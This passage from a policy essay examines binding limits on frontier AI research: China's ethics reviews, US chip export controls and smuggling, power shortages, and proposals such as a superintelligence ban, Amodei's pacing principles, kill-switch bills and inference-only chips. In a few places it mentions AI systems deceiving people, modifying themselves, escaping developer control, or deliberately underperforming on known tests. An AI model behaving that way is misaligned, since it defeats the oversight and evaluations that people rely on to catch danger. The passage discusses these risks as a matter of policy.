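- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses that involve risks to safety or health

The experts normally have another 30 days, and the committee then makes the final decision. It checks these projects again about every six months. The same three categories were already on a broader 2023 list of risky research, so the new measures mainly add a procedure designed for AI.

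On paper, this is a binding limit on research. It applies at the planning stage, a committee can reject a project, and Chinese law backs it with penalties. It is therefore stricter than the AI Act, which exempts research out of respect for freedom of science.

However, the organisation's own committee usually makes the first decision. Geopolitechs compares the continuing checks to the regulation of medicines, but a drug company can't approve its own drug. The committee is supposed to be independent, yet the organisation appoints and pays for it. Outside experts reduce this conflict of interest only for the three listed categories.

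A frontier chatbot could fall into the second category because of its influence on public opinion. But Article 26 may exempt it from the expert review if it is already subject to registration or approval that includes ethical requirements, as many public AI services in China are. The list doesn't include hacking ability or help with biological weapons by name. A coding agent might count as a highly autonomous system, depending on how officials interpret "decision-making" and how the developer describes its use.

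The rules also serve political aims. In its introduction to a translation of the draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, CSET says one purpose of the reviews is to confirm that AI doesn't undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. A project could therefore fail review for reasons that have little to do with physical danger.

It is too early to know how often committees will refuse a project or demand serious changes. The Chinese government was still working out the details in May, when it launched a pilot programme in selected regions, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

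### Scientific freedom and the case for review

Researchers who defend scientific freedom argue that nobody can predict what a line of work will produce. A committee sees the risks in a proposal more easily than the discoveries it might lead to, so it may reject too many proposals. Some infectious-disease experts make this argument against the new American policy. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports their concern that the policy could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

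Vague rules can also discourage permitted work, since a scientist who risks losing five years of funding may avoid anything that might be prohibited. Even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the policy's wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Reviewers of AI research would also have trouble separating permitted from prohibited work, because research on how models deceive people or break into computers helps both attackers and defenders. American law offers researchers some free-speech protection, mostly for publishing results.

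The case for review is that people outside the laboratory may be harmed without having agreed to the risk. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya made this argument when Trump signed the 2025 order, saying in remarks quoted by Reason that the public can now refuse such risks. Scientists, unlike their neighbours, also gain reputation and sometimes money from discoveries, so they aren't neutral judges of whether an experiment is worth the danger.

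Supporters and opponents of limits on AI research can both cite the history of recombinant DNA. The feared disasters didn't happen, which suggests that the early limits were stricter than necessary. But the delay was short, and biotechnology still became a large industry. Researchers learned more about the risks under controlled conditions, and NIH relaxed the rules when the evidence supported it.

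The argument for review is strongest for the few projects that could harm many people. Requiring it for every student's experiment would take a lot of time and money and prevent little harm. Developers plan a frontier training run well ahead, so a 30-day review need not delay it much. The harder problem would be finding reviewers who understand the work and don't depend on the company.

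## Chips, export controls and electricity

A developer that can't get enough chips or electricity has to shrink or postpone a training run, whatever its staff, an ethics committee or a judge thinks of the project. The shortage limits the run even if nobody has assessed how dangerous the model will be.

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. TSMC prints the finest patterns with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each chip also needs stacks of very fast memory, which come almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A government with power over one of these steps can restrict training in another country, as the United States has tried to do with China since October 2022.

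The finished chips need a building with a large power connection. An H100, Nvidia's leading training chip in 2023, draws up to 700 watts, or roughly 1,400 including its share of the power used by the server and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 needs about 140 megawatts, which is about what 115,000 average American homes use.

### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. A supplier needs a BIS licence to send advanced AI chips to certain countries, or to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips will go. Before November 2026 the country list had about 40 entries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Chips from Taiwan also fall under American law, because TSMC makes them with American technology.

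When BIS reviews a licence application, it considers the chip, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Under a "presumption of denial" it normally refuses the licence, while in a case-by-case review it has no default answer. It can also put a company on its Entity List, and suppliers then need a licence to send that company many American products, including ordinary ones.

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200, an H100 with more memory, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

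| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Review of licences for China since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | about 2,400 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | about 20,900 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 2,250 | about 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

Suppliers have repeatedly designed chips to fall just below the limits. Nvidia made the H20 for Chinese customers after BIS tightened its rules in October 2023. In April 2025, BIS began requiring a licence for the H20 too.

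### The H200 approvals

The US government then relaxed the controls. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell H200 and MI325X chips to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government (JD Supra, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January for chips with a TPP below 21,000, a ceiling just above the MI325X's.

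Under the new policy, an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before export, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026). BIS still presumes it will deny licenses for shipments from anywhere else, so a chip made in Taiwan has to go through the United States on its way to China. Asianet Newsable's *US Updates License Review For Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that shipments to China can't exceed half the volume for American customers.

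On 19 November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips between December and May, and that BIS approved 879,000. Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's was 75,000, although the Pentagon lists both as linked to the Chinese military.

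These are large numbers for AI research. If Tencent had put all its chips in one cluster and achieved 40% of their top speed, it could have completed a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in about 19 days.

But Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that suppliers had delivered none of the chips by May, and that a Commerce official described shipments as very few in July. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China. Chinese policy was an obstacle as well as American licences, since officials had discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips in 2025, in order to help domestic chipmakers.

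An export control is a binding limit, since a government can refuse a developer the chips for a training run. But a government can also lift the control quickly. In the H200 case, the administration reversed its policy within weeks, in return for money and without finding that the chips had become less dangerous.

### Smuggling

Chinese developers have also obtained chips without a licence. Typically, a company in a third country buys servers, claims it will use them there and sends them on to China. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, some under false labels.

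The number of chips smuggled to China is hard to estimate because smugglers don't report their sales. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), the former Pentagon official Gregory Allen says that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's advanced chips have reached China and that some are at military AI research organisations.

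Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to lawmakers on 1 December 2026 that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He said Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer that would divert them. Many of the export rules depend on what the seller knew, though a seller can't escape them by deliberately avoiding the facts.

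Enforcement has been slow. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large Nvidia customer. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months on suspicion of smuggling, then handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies from Southeast Asia on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, after the case became a national scandal.

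### Renting chips abroad, and the rule of 16 November

A Chinese developer that could rent the same chips in Malaysia didn't need to smuggle them. BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the customer receives no chip, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and calls the new rule a significant exception to it.

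BIS released the interim rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China or about 20 other places access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) converts this threshold to about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

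That threshold is low for frontier research. At 40% of their top speed, 750 chips would take more than ten years to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP. But they could train some important models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, its leading model of December 2024, in 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. On 750 chips, that would take about five months.

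A developer could try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 chips in each of several places. To prevent this, the rule counts data centres that share work as one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Sites that don't share work could each stay below the threshold, but they would be poorly suited to one large pretraining run because the chips in such a run constantly exchange results. They would work better for small experiments or for running finished models.

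The rule also covers changes in who uses the chips after purchase. For example, a data centre that bought its chips for European customers needs permission before it gives Chinese companies access above the threshold. Data centres already providing such access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers intermediaries that train models for a Chinese company, and that suppliers must treat a data centre's refusal to answer questions about its customers as knowledge of a forbidden use.

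Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt in these countries if the supplier reports the shipments every month.

Parts of the BIS rule on remote GPU access may not survive in court. BIS had earlier asked Congress for a law on remote access, which suggests that it doubted its authority, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the agency's claims about past rentals contestable. Enforcement also depends on data centre operators in other countries identifying their customers truthfully.

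The rule loosened one control by formally repealing most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 but which was never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, restricting the results of AI research as well as the equipment used for it.

### The chip provisions in the defence bill

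Congress may soon make parts of these controls harder to reverse. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to add three measures to the annual defence bill.

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips. (A version that Lau and colleagues described a few days earlier would have made the ban permanent.)
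- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines by companies such as ASML, after a period of negotiation with allied governments.

Congress still had to pass the Match Act, and the White House often asks for changes at this stage. In 2025, for example, Nvidia and the White House persuaded legislators to remove a provision that would have given American buyers priority for AI chips. The Match Act has already been softened to let ASML's staff service restricted machines in China with permission, which an earlier version would have forbidden entirely.

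Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips might not be technically feasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require many cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report the location of Nvidia's chips. If the software works, it would make large diversions easier to notice, though inspectors would still have to find out what had happened to any chip that stopped reporting its location.

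### How far the controls slowed Chinese developers

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the most capable American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This gap doesn't measure the effect of export controls, because American companies also had more money and an earlier start, and nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done with unlimited chips.

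Statements from the developers are more direct evidence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, failed repeatedly and gone back to Nvidia's, which delayed the model.

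Critics of the controls reply that scarcity made Chinese engineers more efficient, and V3 is their best example. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. For a model of this kind, the usual approximation counts only the weights in use:

$$C \approx 6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is a third of the EU's threshold, yet the model performed about as well as leading American ones from earlier in 2024. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and, clearly in response to the controls, reserved part of each chip to manage the H800's slow connections.

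DeepSeek's V3 supports the critics less than it seems to. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules and could sell it legally until BIS tightened them a year later. V3 therefore mostly shows what a good team could do with chips that the first controls failed to stop. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies with far more chips could adopt them, which reduces any advantage China gained from scarcity.

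A stronger objection is that the controls could delay Chinese research for some years and then lose their effect. Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. Restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory are supposed to prevent this, since Huawei needs both to produce advanced chips in large numbers. The objection therefore depends on how soon Chinese companies can build their own machines and memory, and forecasts of that are no more reliable than forecasts of AI.

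### Electricity, memory chips and local votes

American developers can buy the newest chips but can't always power them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that his company risked having chips in storage because it lacked powered buildings to put them in. A data centre can take a year or two to build, and new power lines and gas turbines often take longer.

Texas, where OpenAI trained Astra, has paused grid approvals for large new users such as data centres. By late 2025, large users had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts, while the state's record demand was about 85 gigawatts. Many of these projects will never be built, because developers apply in several places and build in one, but the grid operator has to study them all. A 2025 state law also lets the operator order new users of 75 megawatts or more to cut their consumption in an emergency.

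A pause of this kind delays new sites but doesn't affect existing ones. A company with a connected site can keep training models there and use less of the site's capacity to serve customers. Companies can also avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own electricity, as xAI did in Memphis in 2024, when it brought in gas turbines because the local grid couldn't supply enough.

Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres in the November 2026 elections, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A company blocked by a local ban can look for a site in another county, but if enough places adopt bans, sites with good power connections become scarcer and more expensive. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect households from some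 of the costs of powering data centres.

Memory is scarce too. SK Hynix announced in October 2025 that customers had already reserved its entire output for 2026. The fast memory in AI chips takes up about three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory, so production can't rise quickly without new factories, which take years to build.

Very few of these obstacles were meant to limit AI research. The export controls were, but only in China and the other listed countries. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule because it would help protect America's lead in AI. The Texas pause is meant to protect the grid, and the local measures mostly reflect worries about electricity bills, water and noise, although some of their supporters also want AI development to slow down. Nobody intended the memory shortage. Incidental limits like these end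 when the grid or the factories catch up with demand, whether or not the models have become safer.

### How long a hardware limit lasts

Even if nobody evades a hardware limit, better algorithms weaken it as fast as they weaken a legal compute threshold. If efficiency triples each year, a developer with hardware for only $10^{25}$ FLOP can do work that today needs $10^{26}$ FLOP after about 2.1 years. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, this takes about 1.3 years. Unlike a fixed legal threshold, a hardware limit also weakens as the developer gets more chips. If efficiency triples and the developer's stock of chips doubles each year, the combined gain is sixfold, so the same work is again possible after about 1.3 years.

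Limiting one country's hardware can still keep its developers behind, because their rivals use the better algorithms too. If the leaders' effective compute grows tenfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a developer with equally good methods and a tenth of the hardware stays about a year behind. A seven-month lag would imply a bit more than a quarter of the leaders' hardware. Chinese developers can reduce their lag by training on the outputs of American models, so the hardware gap may be larger than the lag implies.

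If everyone's hardware stopped growing at once, AI would still improve, because better algorithms alone would roughly triple effective compute each year. A hundredfold increase would take 4.2 years instead of two, or possibly longer, since researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also need chips.

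## Proposals for binding limits and the arguments over them

Most shortages of chips and electricity slow AI research by accident. Anyone who wants to limit it on purpose has to decide how early to act, and the British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why this is hard. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem with cars. By the time the harm is known, so many companies and customers depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

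This became known as the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge, who didn't expect better forecasts to solve it, advised decision-makers to prefer options they can easily reverse and to look for early signs of a mistake.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses the dilemma to explain why Anthropic at first supported only disclosure laws such as California's. He feared that detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 would create pointless paperwork and miss the most important risks. By mid-2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft. Waiting for risks to become clear works only if lawmakers still have time to respond once they see each danger, and Amodei worries that governments are already at least a year behind.

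The main proposals of 2026 differ in how much lawmakers would need to know before acting. One bill in Congress would stop the most advanced work now and leave the rules to be written afterwards. Amodei wants an agency to adjust limits as it tests new models. Two other bills and a draft by Anthropic would let officials step in when a disaster is close or has already happened. Some university researchers would change the chips so that few people could train a powerful model, whatever it might turn out to do.

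### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In March 2023, more than 1,000 scientists and business leaders signed a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. No leading developer stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company four months later. A shorter statement in 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a bill against new AI data centres, quotes both appeals.

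Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned these ideas into the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September 2026 as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. It combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause.

The permanent ban covers developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks, which might have covered models already on sale.

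The ban also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. Crowell & Moring also lists speeding up AI research and entering secured computers without authorisation. Some current models probably have these characteristics, since OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability as critical and METR found that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. A strict regulator might therefore use the law to prohibit existing models, though most people would understand it as a ban on future ones.

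The pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold each year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system or deploy an unreleased one, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release.

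This is a low threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so the pause would cover models smaller than GPT-4, which the 2023 letter used as its limit. Taken literally, the rule against modifications would also stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a safety flaw.

People who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forcing a company to dissolve and cancelling its charter.

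Developers could still try to get around the pause. DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the threshold amount of compute, and the yearly adjustment might not keep up with better algorithms. Developers could also move their research to another country, which the bill relies on export controls and future international agreements to prevent.

The length of the pause would depend heavily on the president, who nominates the heads of departments. A president who opposed the law could fill the posts quickly and approve weak rules. Leaving the posts empty would prolong the pause.

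### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and outlined a law based on five principles. Mynavi News and *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (Diario TI) describe the principles in detail.

1. **Risk assessment.** Frontier companies would assess a new model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
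2. **Testing and audits.** A government agency or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. **A waiting period.** For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to improve future frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
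5. **Pacing.** Regulators could block the training or deployment of models above certain levels of ability if safety and security had not improved to match.

The second, fourth and fifth principles would be binding limits on research. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on compute, and such thresholds avoid penalising a large but harmless model. The regulator would have to judge a planned training run from earlier and smaller models, as it would with a training licence. Amodei leaves the specific thresholds to the agency.

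The waiting period, a longer version of Anthropic's voluntary 14 days, would give people time to study a new model before it helped build its successor.

A company could try to avoid the wait by making many improvements, each too small to count as a large increase in ability. The agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait.

Even a company that obeyed the rule could continue its research with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait before each new AI model starts helping with research delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. If a 90-day wait added time at the same rate as the 60-day wait, the delay would be about six months. In his September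 essay, Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two".

In a simpler calculation, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) assumed in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that people would lose control of AI after six more generations of models and that research would stop completely during each wait. Anthropic's 14-day wait would then gain 84 days in all, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would gain about 12 to 18 months. Gould and Bostock's smaller figures suggest that research with the previous model would cancel out much of this gain.

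Häggström wants companies to stop building such systems altogether, even if their competitors carry on. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI also considers the plan too weak. In remarks reproduced by Common Dreams, he says that nothing in it would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". His criticism applies more to the waiting period than to the whole plan, since a strict regulator could use the fifth principle to halt training for much longer than 90 days. But Amodei doesn't say in his outline how strict the regulator must be.

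### Emergency powers

Other proposals leave research alone until something is about to go badly wrong, or already has.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative | Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative | Anthropic, in October 2026 |
| Trigger | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Certain catastrophic incidents that AI systems cause | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
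| What the government could stop | Development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model | Operation of the AI systems | Release or use of a model |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |

The FRONTIER Act reaches furthest into research, because the secretary could suspend a training run. Proving that the danger was imminent would be difficult. An unfinished model may be months away from harming anyone, and its developers may not know what it can do. A company could argue throughout training that any danger was still distant, and an order issued after training would be too late to stop the model from being built.

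The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems. A company could then shut down a model on its own computers if someone noticed the problem, but not copies running elsewhere after the weights had been stolen or published. The act would also do little about the slower danger that each model helps to build a more capable one, because this could continue for years without a catastrophic incident.

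Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic gave privately to members of Congress. The draft would cover only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Commerce would be the only federal agency that could suspend a model.

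None of the incidents that AI companies have disclosed caused close to a billion dollars in damage. The draft doesn't require damage to have occurred, but a judge might reasonably ask why a break-in that did little damage should be evidence of such a large risk. Requiring a court order also protects a company from an official with a political grudge, but it takes up time in an emergency.

Amodei's November principles would give regulators far more power than this draft bill would. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says that the draft is the only federal bill Anthropic has supported, and that it contains none of the sensible measures in Amodei's essay. As an easy test, he suggests that someone write a bill that follows the essay and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports that bill. Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities.

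### Chips that run models but cannot train them

The university researchers propose a rule that does not depend on testing any model. It would restrict chip design, allowing factories to make only chips that run finished models and can't train new ones efficiently. The few governments with power over advanced chip production would have to enforce the rule together.

Such a chip is possible because training a model requires more than running one. To run a model, a chip reads the weights and calculates in one direction, from the text to the next token. In training, chips must also work backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to the error, while storing intermediate results and constantly exchanging updates with thousands of other chips. In the approximation $C \approx 6ND$, the forward calculation accounts for $2ND$ and the backward one for $4ND$.

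Chip designers could hinder training by leaving out fast connections between chips or by supporting only very low-precision numbers. They could also fix a model's weights permanently in the circuits, as the Canadian company Taalas has done with a small model. That would make it almost impossible to train those weights further, but the owner would have to buy new chips to run a newer model.

This is an attractive answer to Collingridge's dilemma because nobody would have to foresee which abilities are dangerous and people could keep using the models they already have. But companies own millions of chips that can train models, and would keep them until they wore out. Governments could register or buy back those chips, though smuggling has shown that advanced chips are hard to track.

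Reinforcement learning offers another way round, because much of it consists of running a model. Suppose a model makes ten equally long attempts at each task, and its developers train it on only the best one. Generating the attempts takes about $2N$ operations per token, ten times over, and training on one takes about $6N$. The share of the work that inference chips could do is

$$\frac{10 \times 2N}{10 \times 2N + 6N} \approx 77\%.$$

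The developer would need older training chips only for the rest. In 2023, Princeton researchers also fine-tuned language models using only forward calculations, by making small random changes to the weights and tracking which ones helped. This method is far too inefficient for pretraining a large model, but it shows that the distinction between running and training a model is not absolute. The proposal would therefore limit pretraining new models much more than improving existing ones.

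It would also stop a lot of harmless research. Hospitals train models to read scans, and safety researchers train small models to study how they fail. Governments could allow them a limited number of training chips, but inspectors would then have to make sure nobody combined those chips into a large cluster.

### Whether uncertainty favours acting now

Supporters of early limits argue that a mistaken limit can be lifted, while a disaster may be permanent. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a similar choice about developing natural land. They found that people who expect to learn more later should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step than a simple comparison of average costs and benefits suggests.

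Suppose a new model would bring benefits worth 20 units, but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs 500. Releasing it immediately has an average value of

$$0.99 \times 20 - 0.01 \times 500 = 14.8,$$

so release seems worthwhile. Now suppose that a year's delay costs one unit of benefits and gives researchers time to develop a test that detects a dangerous model with probability $q$. If the test never rejects a safe model, waiting has an average value of

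$$0.99 \times 19 - 0.01 \times (1-q) \times 500 = 13.81 + 5q.$$

Waiting is better if $q$, the chance that the test catches a dangerous model, is greater than about 0.2. The threshold is this low because the disaster is so much worse than a year's delay. If researchers learn nothing during the year, waiting loses benefits without reducing the danger.

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows that a pause needs a plan for what people will learn during it. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that regulators can reliably judge a model's future dangers. If they are right, a short pause for testing achieves little, and people who fear a disaster have reason to want a ban that lasts until the science improves.

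The case for waiting to regulate is that a rule can also be a mistake. If it restricts the wrong models, companies spend money on compliance and the public may wrongly believe the problem is under control. Laws are also harder to reverse than supporters of early limits tend to assume, because agencies and companies adapt to them and gain an interest in keeping them.

Lawmakers can reduce this risk by writing limits that expire or that an agency can change. The yearly adjustment in the Sanders and Casar bill and the extendable wait in Amodei's plan both follow Collingridge's advice in this respect. But the emergency bills would require officials to recognise the danger in time, which is the difficulty Collingridge's dilemma describes.

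### Competition with China and lost benefits

President Trump calls AI a race that the United States must win, and told the United Nations in September that the winner of "superintelligence wins". If American developers stop and Chinese ones don't, a government that Americans trust less may control the most powerful systems. Casar acknowledges that this is why some people in the industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

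This objection is stronger against longer limits. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). On Gould and Bostock's figures, a 60-day wait before each use of a new model in research could shorten that lead by about four months before superintelligence arrived. The loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese developers train partly on the outputs of American models and would have weaker models to learn from. Export controls could also protect the lead, and Amodei wants Congress to tighten them. A pause of several years in the United States alone would be much harder to defend against this objection.

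An agreement that included China would largely remove the objection. The Sanders and Casar bill would make a worldwide ban on superintelligence the aim of American policy. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if other countries and companies joined. In February, Amodei said much the same about slowing down. thezvi complains that Amodei still hasn't made clear whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone.

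Delay can also harm people by postponing medical advances. Amodei writes in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a year's pause could lead to many deaths, and lifting the pause would not undo that harm. Both his forecast and forecasts of disaster are very uncertain.

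A pause on frontier models would not end all of this work. Scientists could keep using existing models, and many specialised models, including Google DeepMind's protein structure predictor AlphaFold, are trained with far less than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Casar mentions medical breakthroughs as a reason not to pause all AI. The loss from the pause would therefore be the additional benefit of more capable general models, which is smaller than the benefit of AI as a whole but may still be large.

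### Definitions, capture and verification

A law against superintelligence has to define it. The Sanders and Casar definition compares a system with human performance in "most domains", but people could disagree about which domains count and whether the comparison is with an average adult or an expert. Current models outperform most people on many written exams but can't run a research project alone. This ambiguity matters especially for a law with prison sentences, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

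A regulator could publish a list of tests and tell companies in advance whether a planned system would be legal. This would make the definition clear but perhaps not accurate, because developers train models to do well on known tests and could also train them to do badly. Amodei avoids the problem for now by leaving the thresholds to an agency, which would at least have newer models to study than Congress does.

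Critics also fear that big companies will shape any law to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, says that only firms with large legal teams could meet Amodei's rules, so existing leaders would write them and keep newcomers out. Amodei replies that the rules would apply only to frontier companies. Anthropic's draft similarly exempts developers that earn no more than $500 million a year from AI and spend no more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This protects small companies, but a newcomer would face the full cost of compliance just as it began to compete with the leaders.

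Westover and Sheffield worry about another kind of capture, in which companies continue dangerous work with official approval. A regulator might hesitate to refuse companies that provide its information and perhaps its staff's future jobs. Embedded evaluators would give the regulator an independent source of information, but they would work alongside the people they assess. Neither risk justifies letting the companies regulate themselves, although weak official approval could be worse than none if it stopped outsiders from asking questions.

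Le Pogam also asks who would control officials with the power to shut down AI systems. That power could be misused for political ends. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 Trump pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate the chief executive who had just resigned. A president willing to intervene in one company's management could use a licensing agency to favour friendly developers. In his earlier essay, Amodei wanted protections against favouritism and a list of specific risks that would justify blocking a model. Publishing the reasons for each decision and granting a right of appeal would also help.

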